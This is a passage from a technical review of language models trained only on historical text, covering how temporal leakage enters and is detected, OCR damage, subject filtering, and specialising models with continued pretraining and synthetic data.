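*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of imitation by taking the correct answers from real texts. Its 866 questions come from 187 English-language sources published between 1831 and 1930, including diaries, textbooks and trial records. In one version of the test, the researchers check whether a model gives the real answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. In this version, talkie did better than its web-trained twin in every category. It chose correctly on 39.5% of the questions about missing sentences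 and phrases, against 18.2% for the twin, and on 44.0% of those about knowledge and inference, against 34.1%. Style helps talkie here too, because the twin can give modern wording a higher probability than the authentic answer.

Kocur found something similar in Polish. His largest model scores 1.15 bits per byte (lower is better) on period text that he kept out of training, while Bielik, a modern Polish model with about four times the parameters, scores 1.57. Nearly all of that text comes from scans, so some of the advantage may come from familiarity with old spelling and scanning errors.

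The results are very different when models have to write their own answers. On the knowledge and inference questions, the conversational version of talkie scores 22.6 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 96.1. On filling in missing sentences and phrases, the scores are 6.3 and 93.0. Talkie does better at writing a passage that suits a given author and date, where its 32.9 is behind GPT-6 Astra's 71.4 but ahead of GPT-4o, from 2024. Surprisingly, talkie is also worse than GPT-6 Astra at matching the style of a requested date. The cutoff on its training text doesn't teach it how style changed before then, and its answers sound about 13 years too modern on average, perhaps because more of that text comes from the later decades.

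Underwood and colleagues think that talkie has trouble following the instructions in these questions, and a result from Luo and colleagues supports this. Luo and colleagues asked models to explain historical events and give the year, and counted an answer as correct only if it had the right year and added something true to the description in the question. For events before its cutoff, talkie's score rose from 2.9% before its training in conversation to 34.5% after it. Talkie is unlikely to have learned that much history from the extra training, so most of those facts were probably already in its weights. TypewriterLM's best score was 6.2%. The test included only events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could explain, so it may leave out events that were famous in 1913 but are obscure now.

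### Scarce text and bad scans

The amount of text written before 1914 is fixed. Levine and colleagues' trillion tokens of historical English would be a fifteenth of FineWeb, and enough text is harder to find in other languages. For Polish from 1800 to 1918, the Internet Archive lists about 358,000 items, and Kocur collected from that list until his searches turned up nothing more. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the resulting text is enough for a model of about 350 million parameters. A larger Polish model from that period would need repeated text or text from other libraries. In Kocur's tests, adding parameters improved predictions about twice as much as a second pass over the text.

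Much of the text that does exist is in bad condition. All of it was on paper, so it has to go through optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns page images into text. Levine and colleagues show a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* on which "the people" has become "^he people" and later sentences are unreadable. To measure the damage, they trained models on OCR versions and human transcriptions of the same pre-1931 books, using the same amount of computation. Averaged over 63 tests, the raw OCR text gave 30% of the learning efficiency of the human transcription, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to nearly 70%. They do not explain how they calculate learning efficiency, so these figures are hard to translate into test scores, but the loss is clearly large.

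Misread letters may be a smaller problem than mixed-up page layouts. Kocur took twenty passages of about 400 characters from his corpus and tried to correct them by hand. In eleven of them, only 0.68% of the characters were wrong. He couldn't correct the other nine because the software had mixed up the page layout, such as by reading straight across two newspaper columns or inserting part of a neighbouring article. A filter that checks individual lines will miss these errors, because each line looks fine by itself. Twenty passages are a small sample, and Kocur worked without the page images. But if English newspapers have the same problem, it could help explain why cleaning recovers only part of the loss.

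Developers can discard bad scans, but then they have even less text. Luo and colleagues kept only books with a quality score above 92. This requirement, the limit on dates and their other filters reduced Harvard's collection from 242 billion tokens to about 53 billion. Another option is to scan everything again with better software. Modern AI systems read old pages more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems tend to insert modern facts into the transcription, so the group is building its own OCR system.

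### What old libraries leave out

Historical models also lose a lot of subject matter, some of which has little to do with dates. A library from 1913 covers levers and the seasons but not DNA or plate tectonics. It also lacks most of the informal writing common on the web, such as forum posts in which people ask for help and get an answer. Such writing is probably useful for learning to hold a conversation.

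"Everything printed before 1918" is also an exaggeration. About 94% of the scanned documents in Kocur's corpus are issues of periodicals, and nearly four fifths of the text comes from one digital library, the Jagiellonian in Kraków. The corpus has none of the newspapers and magazines held by Poland's National Library, whose OCR text required a login when he collected the corpus. If the Jagiellonian neglected a region or a type of publication, the model will contain little information about it. Luo and colleagues' corpus depends even more heavily on a single institution and consists almost entirely of books. When a historian uses such a model to study the views of a period, its answers also partly reflect what a few librarians chose to buy and scan.

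None of these experiments measures how much scarce text, bad scans, narrow subject matter and the style of the tests each contribute to the gap between historical and modern models. The factors also vary between comparisons. All four put TypewriterLM at a disadvantage against Qwen3-4B, but talkie and its twin were trained on the same amount of text, so only the other three apply to them.

### Does removing future text cost "very little"?

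Web text from 2013 onwards is plentiful, written in modern English, and needs no scanning. The yearly models that Kelly and colleagues trained on it should therefore give a better idea of how much a cutoff by itself reduces performance. They conclude that keeping out future text sacrifices "very little" performance, based on a comparison of their December 2024 model with well-known models that have no such restriction.

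| Test | Kelly and colleagues' 4B | Gemma-3-1B | LLaMA-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 78.9 | 74.8 | 79.7 | 80.0 |
| HellaSwag | 72.2 | 62.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 39.0 | 37.0 | 44.4 | 43.0 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 64.2 | 58.9 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 63.0 | 66.4 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
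| ARC-Challenge | 35.1 | 38.3 | 44.3 | 54.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 54.4 | 72.2 | 72.1 | 81.8 |
| Average | 58.1 | 58.5 | 66.1 | 69.2 |

The 4-billion-parameter model is well ahead of earlier models of its type, such as ChronoGPT, which averages 48.9. On PIQA, it comes within about a point of Gemma-3-4B, a Google model of the same size. But it is 27 points behind on ARC-Easy and 11 points behind on average, which is not a small gap. Even Gemma-3-1B, with a quarter of the parameters, does slightly better on average. BoolQ is the most relevant of these tests for an assistant that has to answer from supplied text, because the passage is in the prompt. The model scores 63% on BoolQ, compared with 50% for random guessing.

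Missing future text can hardly explain these low scores, though. The copy in the table was trained on web pages up to the end of 2024. LLaMA-7B came out in 2023, so its training text must end earlier, yet it still scores eight points higher on average. The comparison therefore can't show how much a cutoff affects performance. To measure that, Kelly and colleagues would need a twin like talkie's, with the same design and the same amount of text but no limit on dates. Their yearly copies can't serve this purpose, because each was trained on more text than the one before, as well as on later text.

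Kelly and colleagues attribute most of the gap to scale. Their larger model scores about four points higher on average than their smaller one, but Gemma-3-1B's score suggests that a lack of parameters isn't the main cause. The choice of training text may matter more. On ARC, their model scores 54.4% and 35.1%, close to talkie's 55.8% and 35.6%, and the two models used broadly similar amounts of computation. The two papers may have run the test slightly differently. Still, it would be odd for a model to learn no more school science from the web up to 2024 than from a 1930 library, unless the web text contained little school science or the model learned poorly from it.

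Two other results from the same paper come closer to measuring the effect of the date. Kelly and colleagues used their models to turn news articles from 2014 to 2020 into numbers for choosing stocks. They processed each year's articles with the copy from the previous December, then again with the final copy, which was trained on text up to 2024. Risk-adjusted returns were about as good without the later text. They also fine-tuned the yearly copies to follow instructions. On a test of instruction following, the fine-tuned copies from 2013 to 2020 averaged 2 to 4 points below those from 2021 to 2024, but without fine-tuning the older copies were slightly ahead. A cutoff in the recent past may therefore well do little harm to performance, as Kelly and colleagues say, although the table of test scores is not evidence for this.

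Such a cutoff would plausibly do little harm to a model's performance, because it leaves almost all of the web's variety in place. Even the web of 2013 had news, recipes, arguments, homework help and computer code. The copy from December 2021 would fit the astronomy textbook's date quite well, but because it is so varied, it probably includes many other pages about Neptune.

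## How outside knowledge gets into a restricted model, and how it is detected

Talkie's training text was supposed to end with 1930, but later text evidently got into the corpus. When asked about the US president in 1936, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters named Franklin D. Roosevelt and three New Deal laws, although it dated two of the laws to 1935 instead of 1933. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the larger model also has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

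### Later text in old archives

Developers mostly have to trust the dates in library catalogues, and some of those dates are wrong. Kocur found the word "hitler" in 331 of the documents he had collected as Polish texts from 1800 to 1918. He also found 13 scans from the Internet Archive's lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright. The catalogue dates for all 13 looked normal.

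Searching the documents for later years produces false alarms, because old texts also mention the future. Kocur's corpus includes a loan from 1908 that runs until 1968 and a humorous story from 1905 set in 1953. Scanning errors also create false dates, as when 1289 in an encyclopedia became 1989. Names can mislead too, since "Stalin" appears as a surname in the press of 1914. Kocur therefore removed a document on a single sign only if that sign was strong, such as "gestapo" or a copyright notice. A weaker sign, such as a web address, counted only if the document also tended to use the spelling that became standard in 1918. Including duplicates, he removed 3,733 documents, about 2.5% of the text.

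An old book can contain newer text, such as an editor's introduction, footnotes or a library stamp. Luo and colleagues removed ownership stamps like "Harvard College Library" from their corpus. They mention that TimeCapsuleLLM, which was trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

Translations are harder to spot. One of Kocur's sources, the Polish online library Wolne Lektury, classifies works by literary period, not by date of translation. After training, Kocur found that 90 later documents had passed his filters, including 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. The 90 documents make up 0.04% of the corpus. All works whose author or translator lived past 1918 make up 0.38%, or very roughly 26 million tokens. That is more than twice the size of the fifty astronomy textbooks imagined earlier, although many of these works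 may well date from before 1918.

Journals and yearbooks cause a different problem because their main date in the Harvard collection may be the year the series began, whereas a book's is the year of printing. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so a volume that mentions "The Republic of Czecho-Slovakia, declared October 18, 1918" could pass as a text from before 1913. When Luo and colleagues prompted TypewriterLM for the year of the republic's founding, it gave November 27, 1918. This matches neither the date in the volume nor the real one (October 28), so the model apparently retained the year but generated an incorrect day and month.

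An earlier version of TypewriterLM could explain the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues trace this to the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. They have not yet found the source of a correct answer about the International Labour Organization, which was founded in 1919.

Recent web text is easier to date safely because crawlers record when they save each page. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, used these dates to train twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. A page saved in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s, but it can't contain text from 2016.

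### Modern models that prepare or judge the training data

Even a corpus with perfect dates can pick up modern facts from the AI systems that transcribe it, as Levine and colleagues found. Such systems are vision-language models, which combine what is visible on the page with expectations about what text usually contains. According to *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), which examines transcriptions of historical Uruguayan documents, these expectations may become a liability when the page is badly damaged. (CER is the character error rate.)

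Ordinary accuracy scores may not reveal the problem. For Ancient Greek and Arabic print, *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) found that overall accuracy does not clearly separate vision-language models from traditional software, but the kinds of errors do. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) compared a conventional recognition model, TrOCR, with the vision-language model Qwen on eighteenth-century print. TrOCR turned "Celtæ" into "Celteze", which a reader would notice. Qwen sometimes substituted a plausible word, which can change the meaning with no visible sign of an error. These studies are mainly about wrong words, which are not necessarily modern ones. The direct evidence that modern facts get in is Levine and colleagues' own experience, for which they give no figures.

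Outside knowledge can also enter during post-training. Few old books consist of someone asking for help and getting it, so developers are tempted to have a modern model write the training examples. The developer of GPT-1900 used answers written freely by modern models, and talkie's last round of training used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

Such examples can affect a model even if they contain no modern facts. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training a model to give nineteenth-century bird names made it act as if it were from the nineteenth century in general. Training a historical model on answers written in a modern style could plausibly make it act as if it were from a later period.

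A modern model can also influence a restricted one just by judging its answers. To improve talkie's ability to follow instructions, Levine and colleagues had it answer invented requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. They then used online direct preference optimisation to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. But Claude judged by modern standards, and after this training the 7-billion-parameter version answered in listicles. Levine and colleagues hope to use their own historical models as judges instead.

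### Filtering documents and restricting words

Talkie's main defence is a classifier that scores whole documents based on anachronistic runs of words. It should easily catch a book on the United Nations, but one modern footnote in a 400-page history may hardly change the document's score. Levine and colleagues are working on more advanced classifiers.

Luo and colleagues wanted to keep modern language out of post-training too, so they built the training answers from old passages under a strict rule, *lexical grounding*. Let p be the source passage, V(p) the set of words in it, and A a short list of function words such as "the", "this" and "thou". Software accepts an answer y only if

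words(y) ⊆ V(p) ∪ A and numerals(y) ⊆ V(p).

Every word in an answer must come from the passage or the short list, and every numeral must come from the passage. For example, an answer based on an astronomy book from 1890 could not mention a spacecraft. The software allows for changes of word form and for words that the scan split or ran together, but it discards any answer that breaks the rule in another way.

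The rule restricts only the words in an answer, so a claim from outside the passage can still get through. If the 1890 passage says that Mars has two satellites and Neptune one, the rule would allow the answer "Neptune has two satellites", which nobody knew until 1949. The rule also can't help when the passage is later than its catalogue date, as with the volume on mineral resources.

The answers use old words, but modern models still helped decide which questions and answers were good. For the first 1,000 examples, a modern model ranked the candidate answers and Claude Opus wrote instructions to go with them, which human annotators then reviewed. TypewriterLM learned from these examples to write instructions for further passages, and a modern model filtered the results down to 287,860 pairs.

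Yan and colleagues used almost the same rule for their yearly models and also applied it to the questions. Qwen3-4B chose most of the documents, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote about 60,000 pairs for each year. Yan and colleagues conclude that the pairs contain no information from beyond the source document. This claim is too strong, for the same reason as in the Neptune example, but a model summarising a page probably won't often add a later fact this way.

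The restriction doesn't seem to make post-training much less effective. When Yan and colleagues used their pairs to train Kelly and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, it averaged 44.0 across seven tests, compared with 40.3 for the version Kelly and colleagues fine-tuned themselves.

### Measuring a model's surprise at later events

One way to look for leaks is to measure how improbable a model finds a description of a later event. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on that takes up B bytes, the surprise in *bits per byte* is

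BPB = − Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / (B · ln 2).

The sum is the same penalty as in pretraining. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits, and dividing by B makes models with different tokenizers comparable. In English, a byte is usually one letter, space or punctuation mark. At 1 bit per byte, the model gives each byte a probability of one half on average, and at 4 bits, one sixteenth.

Levine and colleagues applied this method to nearly 5,000 descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. Talkie's surprisal rises for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. Luo and colleagues built the HISTORY-EVENT test set from 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 in Wikipedia's timelines. TypewriterLM's surprisal averages 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for those after it, and talkie's averages are 1.14 and 1.61. The surprisal of Llama-3.1-8B,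 a modern model, stays roughly level over the whole period.

The rise begins shortly before each historical model's cutoff, perhaps because people had not yet written much about the latest events. The rise suggests that the cutoffs mostly work, but it is an average over many events, so a few leaked ones would barely change it.

Surprise also depends on vocabulary. The Polish phrase for "second world war" scores only 0.73 bits per byte on Kocur's largest model, because all three words were common in 1900. "NKWD", the Polish abbreviation for the Soviet secret police, scores 8.17. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model has information about an event, and a high score may only mean that a word is unfamiliar.

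Kocur noticed a further problem with his test. He had used some of its modern words to decide which documents to remove, so the model was bound to predict them poorly. He repeated the test with 14 modern words that his filter never used, including the Polish words for penicillin, radar and helicopter. The result was almost the same, at 4.00 bits per byte for these words and 0.89 for words from the period. The modern model Bielik shows no such gap on the original words (1.26 for modern words and 1.39 for period ones).

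A test like this would miss old words with new meanings. Kakhbod and Li (2025), in *NoLBERT*, trained a model on text from 1976 to 1995 and tested it on 20 such words. For example, the model had to fill in the hidden word "token" in a sentence about a token of gratitude and in another about a governance token for a "DAO", a type of online organisation. It gave the hidden words much higher probabilities in their older senses. Some of the difference may come from the other words in the sentences, since a model trained on text up to 1995 would also handle "DAO" poorly.

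### Asking about later events

A more direct test is to ask the model. Luo and colleagues' questions about historical events, on which talkie did much better than TypewriterLM, come from HISTORY-EVENT. They left out 196 events whose descriptions contained a year. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could answer 1,744 of the remaining 2,148, and it also graded the historical models' answers. The scores in the previous section use the strict criterion, which requires both the right year and a true detail. The relaxed criterion requires only the true detail. The table shows the percentage of events that each model recalled.

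| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff: strict | Before cutoff: relaxed | After cutoff: strict | After cutoff: relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM (287,860 examples) | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| TypewriterLM (1,030 examples) | 1913 | 3.6 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
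| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

No model recalls more than 0.1% of later events on the strict criterion or 0.9% on the relaxed one. TimeCapsuleLLM recalls no later events at all, but on the strict criterion it recalls no permitted events either. The test might well give the same result even if the model's corpus contained a complete history of the twentieth century.

A rough correction can account for leaked events that the model doesn't recall. Suppose a model recalls a share r of the events in its training text, and leaked text covers a share s of the later events. The model should then recall about r × s of the later events, so s is roughly the recall after the cutoff divided by the recall before it. On the strict criterion, TypewriterLM recalled one of 1,168 later events (0.086%) and 6.2% of earlier ones, so s is about 1.4%, or 16 events. On the relaxed criterion, s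 is about 3% for TypewriterLM and 1.7% for talkie.

These estimates could be too low or too high. Leaked events probably appear in only a few documents, which makes them harder to recall than famous permitted ones, so the true share could be higher. It could also be lower, because the question already says what happened and some relaxed successes may be lucky guesses. Mr. Chatterbox recalls almost nothing from its own period but still gets one later event right.

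The test also misses known leaks. Talkie scores zero on the strict criterion even though its developers have found that it contains details about the United Nations. The test would not reveal later social attitudes either, which Luo and colleagues mention as a possible, hard-to-detect form of leakage.

Leaks can also show up as forecasts that are too good. Yan and colleagues had their models classify 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. For each headline, they compared the model version from the year before with the newest version. A signal one standard deviation better went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher for the older versions and 0.330 points higher for the newest. They attribute the improvement to leaked information about the outcomes, but the newest version is also slightly better on general tests, so some of the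 gain may come from greater ability. They found a gain for Kelly and colleagues' model too, although Kelly and colleagues had found in their own comparison that later text made little difference to risk-adjusted returns.

### Facts that a model can work out

Some knowledge that looks like a leak may be a deduction. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), which deals with models that make forecasts as if from an earlier date, gives a definition that allows for this. Let K(t) be everything publicly known at time t. For any claim c,

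τ(c) = the earliest t at which c is in K(t) or derivable from K(t),

and c counts as leakage only if τ(c) is later than the chosen date. A model from 1913 that worked out a later discovery from older facts would not be leaking. This seems right in principle, but somebody has to decide what was derivable in 1913, and hindsight makes many discoveries look obvious.

Deduction is a bigger problem for developers who have removed a fact on purpose. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model could recover such a fact from scattered hints. They gave five large cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements of these cities' distances and directions from other cities. No statement gave a hidden city's real name, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away so that the answer would not be obvious. The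 fine-tuned model could often identify City 50337, its country and what people eat there, without writing out any reasoning and with none of the distances in its input.

The results were unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated patterns, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. The models also already knew about Paris, so they only had to connect a new name to a familiar place. Working out a fact that is missing from the training text could be much harder. A later study, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), reports that models can also use facts from earlier training to make inferences about later data. Historical models are probably too weak to do much of this, but the risk should grow as they improve.

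### Leaving a subject out of pretraining

A developer can filter training data by subject instead of by time period, which is closer to what the astronomy assistant needs. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with areas of biology that could be relevant to biological weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Their strictest filter removed any training document that contained two or more of these terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter.

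A filtered model could beat chance on the standard multiple-choice test without knowing the subject, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% and random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options together, and compared the probabilities it gave to each. On that version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. The researchers observed no loss in unrelated subjects.

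O'Brien and colleagues then wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so a model can evidently lack knowledge of a subject and still read about it. This makes misuse harder to prevent, which was the researchers' goal, but it is encouraging for anyone who wants answers from a fixed set of texts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could use this ability by keeping sensitive knowledge in a database and opening it only to trusted users.

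The questions, however, were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract at hand, so the result doesn't show that a filtered model could follow a long argument in a field absent from its training data. The filtered models' training data also included plenty of other science.

Removing whole documents discards useful text, because a page about something else may contain two sentences on the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), instead filtered out individual tokens, aiming to remove medicine while keeping neighbouring subjects such as biology. Marosi and Antal, in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), report that this filtering worked better in larger models, but that fine-tuning on the missing material restored the lost ability with less than 0.2% as many tokens as pretraining.

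O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology, which makes them seem tougher. But the two results may not conflict, because that amount is equal to only 0.06% of the models' 550 billion training tokens.

Marosi and Antal studied why withheld abilities return so quickly. They trained a chess model on complete games but left replies to check out of the training loss, so the model was never rewarded for predicting them. The model then gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check. Among the legal replies, however, its top choice matched the move played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a normal model and 30% for chance. It had learned most of what makes a good reply from the rest of the game. When they included the replies in the loss again, the best-trained models needed less than 1% of the data that a new model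 would need to reach the same level, or 3 to 8% including a warm-up period.

They also give a formula for partial filtering. Let f be the share of the withheld examples that stays in training, O₁ the odds of a correct answer from a model trained on all of them, and O₀ the odds from a model trained on none. If the models are equally good at everything else, then

O(f) = f · O₁ + (1 − f) · O₀.

In the best chess models, O₀ was about 1.4% of O₁. If 1% of the examples slip through, the odds rise to about 2.4% of O₁, so a small leak has a noticeable effect, but the model still performs far worse than a normal one. The formula also worked for a 7-billion-parameter model that had seen only some of the statements about countries' capitals, but it needed adjusting for several other skills.

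Marosi and Antal found that withheld material becomes easier to learn as a model gets better at everything else. A capable general model trained without astronomy would therefore probably pick up the subject quickly from a small amount of text, whether from the designated textbook or from text the filter missed.

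## Specialising a model in one field: from scratch or on top of a general model

Developers usually make a model for medicine, law or finance by training a general model further on texts from the field, which is called *continued pretraining*. They can also pretrain a new model on the field's texts alone, or on a mixture of those texts and general ones.

Biomedical researchers had this debate early. BioBERT (2020) was made by further training BERT, Google's general model, on biomedical text, while PubMedBERT (2021) was trained from scratch on biomedical papers alone. According to *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026), PubMedBERT's developers thought the main weakness of BioBERT's approach was its vocabulary. BioBERT inherited BERT's general tokenizer, which splits unfamiliar medical terms into fragments. In finance, Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT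 (2023), a 50-billion-parameter model, on roughly equal parts financial and general text.

Other subjects are kept out only when a model is pretrained entirely on the field's texts, and a whole field is still much wider than one textbook. Pretraining on a mixture deliberately includes general text, and continued pretraining adds the field's texts to what the model has already learned.

### Which approach gives the better model

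For small models that label or classify text, the better approach depends on the task. *The Word and the Way* (2026) compares several approaches for German medical text. Models given continued pretraining learned fastest and predicted the text best, but models trained from scratch did well at classification, and a version with its own medical vocabulary was best at recognising specialised terms.

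For models that generate text, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Maini and colleagues, 2026) compared mixing a field's texts into pretraining with using them only afterwards. The researchers, who work at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, of which up to 5% came from a single field (chemistry, written music or mathematical proofs). At 5%, training went through the field's 300 million tokens about 33 times. The researchers then trained every model further on the field's texts alone.

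The mixture did best in all three fields, although it reduced the final penalty on unseen text from the field by only 0.8 to 2.0%. Achieving even small reductions like these in other ways can take more pretraining or a larger model. The other models needed 1.4 to 1.75 times as many pretraining tokens to reach their best result as the mixture needed to match it. In mathematical proofs, the mixture also beat a general model with three times as many parameters, but in chemistry it closed only 23% of the gap between the two sizes.

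The advantage depends on having enough text. With 3 or 30 million tokens of music, mixing it in from the start stopped helping in long training runs and sometimes did harm, because the model read the same pieces too often. With 30 million tokens, adding the music in the last tenth of pretraining worked better, but with 3 million even that caused overfitting. The fifty astronomy textbooks imagined earlier, at 10 million tokens, fall between these two amounts.

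Most organisations can't afford to pretrain a large model, so they mainly need to know whether specialised training would improve an existing one. The evidence is mixed. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Malaquias Junior and colleagues continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting texts. The specialised models beat the general ones at every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on medical benchmarks and found that recent medical models usually did better than the general models they were built on.

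Other comparisons favoured general models. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B understood medical jargon less well than the general version. In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), three medical models did worse than their general counterparts at judging how well papers report clinical trials. Age may be part of the explanation, since Warner and colleagues left out medical models they considered badly outdated. The newer models' gains may also come from better post-training rather than from more medical text.

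The result on clinical trials is the most relevant to grounded answering, because the models could check most of the criteria by looking in the supplied paper. Extra medical training evidently didn't make them better at reading a medical paper, and it may have made them worse.

The strongest general models outperform the medical ones. On Medmarks questions with checkable answers, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an average win rate of 66%, against 60% for Baichuan M3, the best medical model. Qwen3 235B, a general model of the same size as Baichuan M3, also had 60%. On open-ended tasks, Baichuan M3 had a higher win rate than Qwen3 (57% against 52%) but a lower one than GPT-5.2 (64%). *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* cautions that such comparisons also reflect differences in architecture and scale, so they don't show that medical training is useless.

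### Why a model learns little from a fact stated once

Continued pretraining seems to change a model's style sooner than its knowledge. Doll and colleagues trained eight Qwen models on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text and tested 18 checkpoints of each. A judge model's preference for the further-trained models' answers reached 90% of its total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while scores on multiple-choice questions took 3.5 billion. The difference is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), but it is a reason not to judge what a textbook assistant has learned by how much it sounds like the textbook.

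A small corpus makes learning facts harder still. Training on "Neptune's largest moon is Triton" makes "Triton" more likely after those particular words, but it may not help the model answer "Which planet does Triton orbit?" Berglund and colleagues named one form of this problem the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to produce "B is A". A textbook may state a famous fact only once, whereas the web states it in hundreds of wordings that cover most of the ways people might ask about it.

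O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested this with invented facts, such as a metal that melts when cooled. They taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twenty facts, one after another. When they repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the model could often recite a new fact but not apply it, and by the end it correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen. With 24 varied examples per fact, it correctly answered 46%. The original model scored 91% when given the fact in its input, although the marking was more lenient.

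Mixing the designated texts into a lot of web text can also keep a model from learning them. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed web text with invented biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million parameters also recalled almost none when their share was 30% or less, but at 40% its accuracy jumped to 80%.

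Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. A small model reduces its total penalty most by learning patterns that are common in web text, and storing biographies becomes worthwhile only when they make up a large enough share of the training mixture. Larger models need a smaller share. A mixture can therefore improve a model's predictions of a field's text, as Baek and colleagues found, without teaching it many of the field's facts.

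### Turning a small corpus into a large one

If the texts express each fact in too few ways, a general model can write more versions. Yang, Band and colleagues tried this in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), using 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, has three steps.

1. **Extracting entities.** GPT-4 Turbo reads a document and lists its important people, places and concepts. For the astronomy page, the list might include Triton, Neptune and retrograde orbits.
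2. **Writing about the links.** For pairs and triples of these entities, GPT-4 Turbo receives the document again and writes about how they are related in it. This produced 455 million tokens.
3. **Training on the result.** Yang and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 3 8B with two passes over the new text, plus some general text.

Training on EntiGraph's synthetic text raised the model's closed-book score on four-option questions about the books from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original books lowered the score, and training on paraphrases of them helped much less than EntiGraph. With RAG, the ordinary Llama model scored 60.4% and the EntiGraph model 62.6%. Training on the synthetic text therefore gave about 80% of the improvement that RAG gave, but added only about two points when combined with RAG. GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the right document in its input, so a model's ability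 to use a document in its input mattered far more than training on the books' content.

It may seem odd that rewriting helps when it adds no new facts. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simplified mathematical model, in which the source states each possible link between two entities with probability p. Each round of writing picks two entities at random. If a chain of stated links connects them, the new text spells out the links from the first entity to every other entity in the chain. Otherwise it adds nothing. After t rounds, the share of links that the trained model has learned is roughly

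Acc(t) ≈ p + C · (1 − Σₖ μ(k) · (1 − aₖ)ᵗ).

C determines the most the writing can add, μ(k) is the proportion of pairs learned at a particular rate, and aₖ is that rate. The curve eventually levels off because more writing can't add a link that doesn't follow from the source.

In practice, GPT-4 Turbo writes the text, and it has plenty of knowledge from outside the source. When writing about Triton and Neptune, it might explain how a planet captures a moon, and the new model would then learn that along with the textbook's facts. Yang and colleagues include the source document in every request to discourage GPT-4 Turbo from making things up, but it can still add true facts that aren't in the document. Instruction data written by modern models has a similar problem.

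In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) have the model generate its own study material. For each document, it first proposes strategies, such as a timeline or a self-quiz, and then writes text that follows them. The table gives the percentage of questions Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly after different kinds of training. SimpleWikiQA questions cover obscure facts from Wikipedia, and FinanceBench questions cover companies' financial reports.

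| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench: finding information | FinanceBench: all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| No further training, but the right document in the input | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

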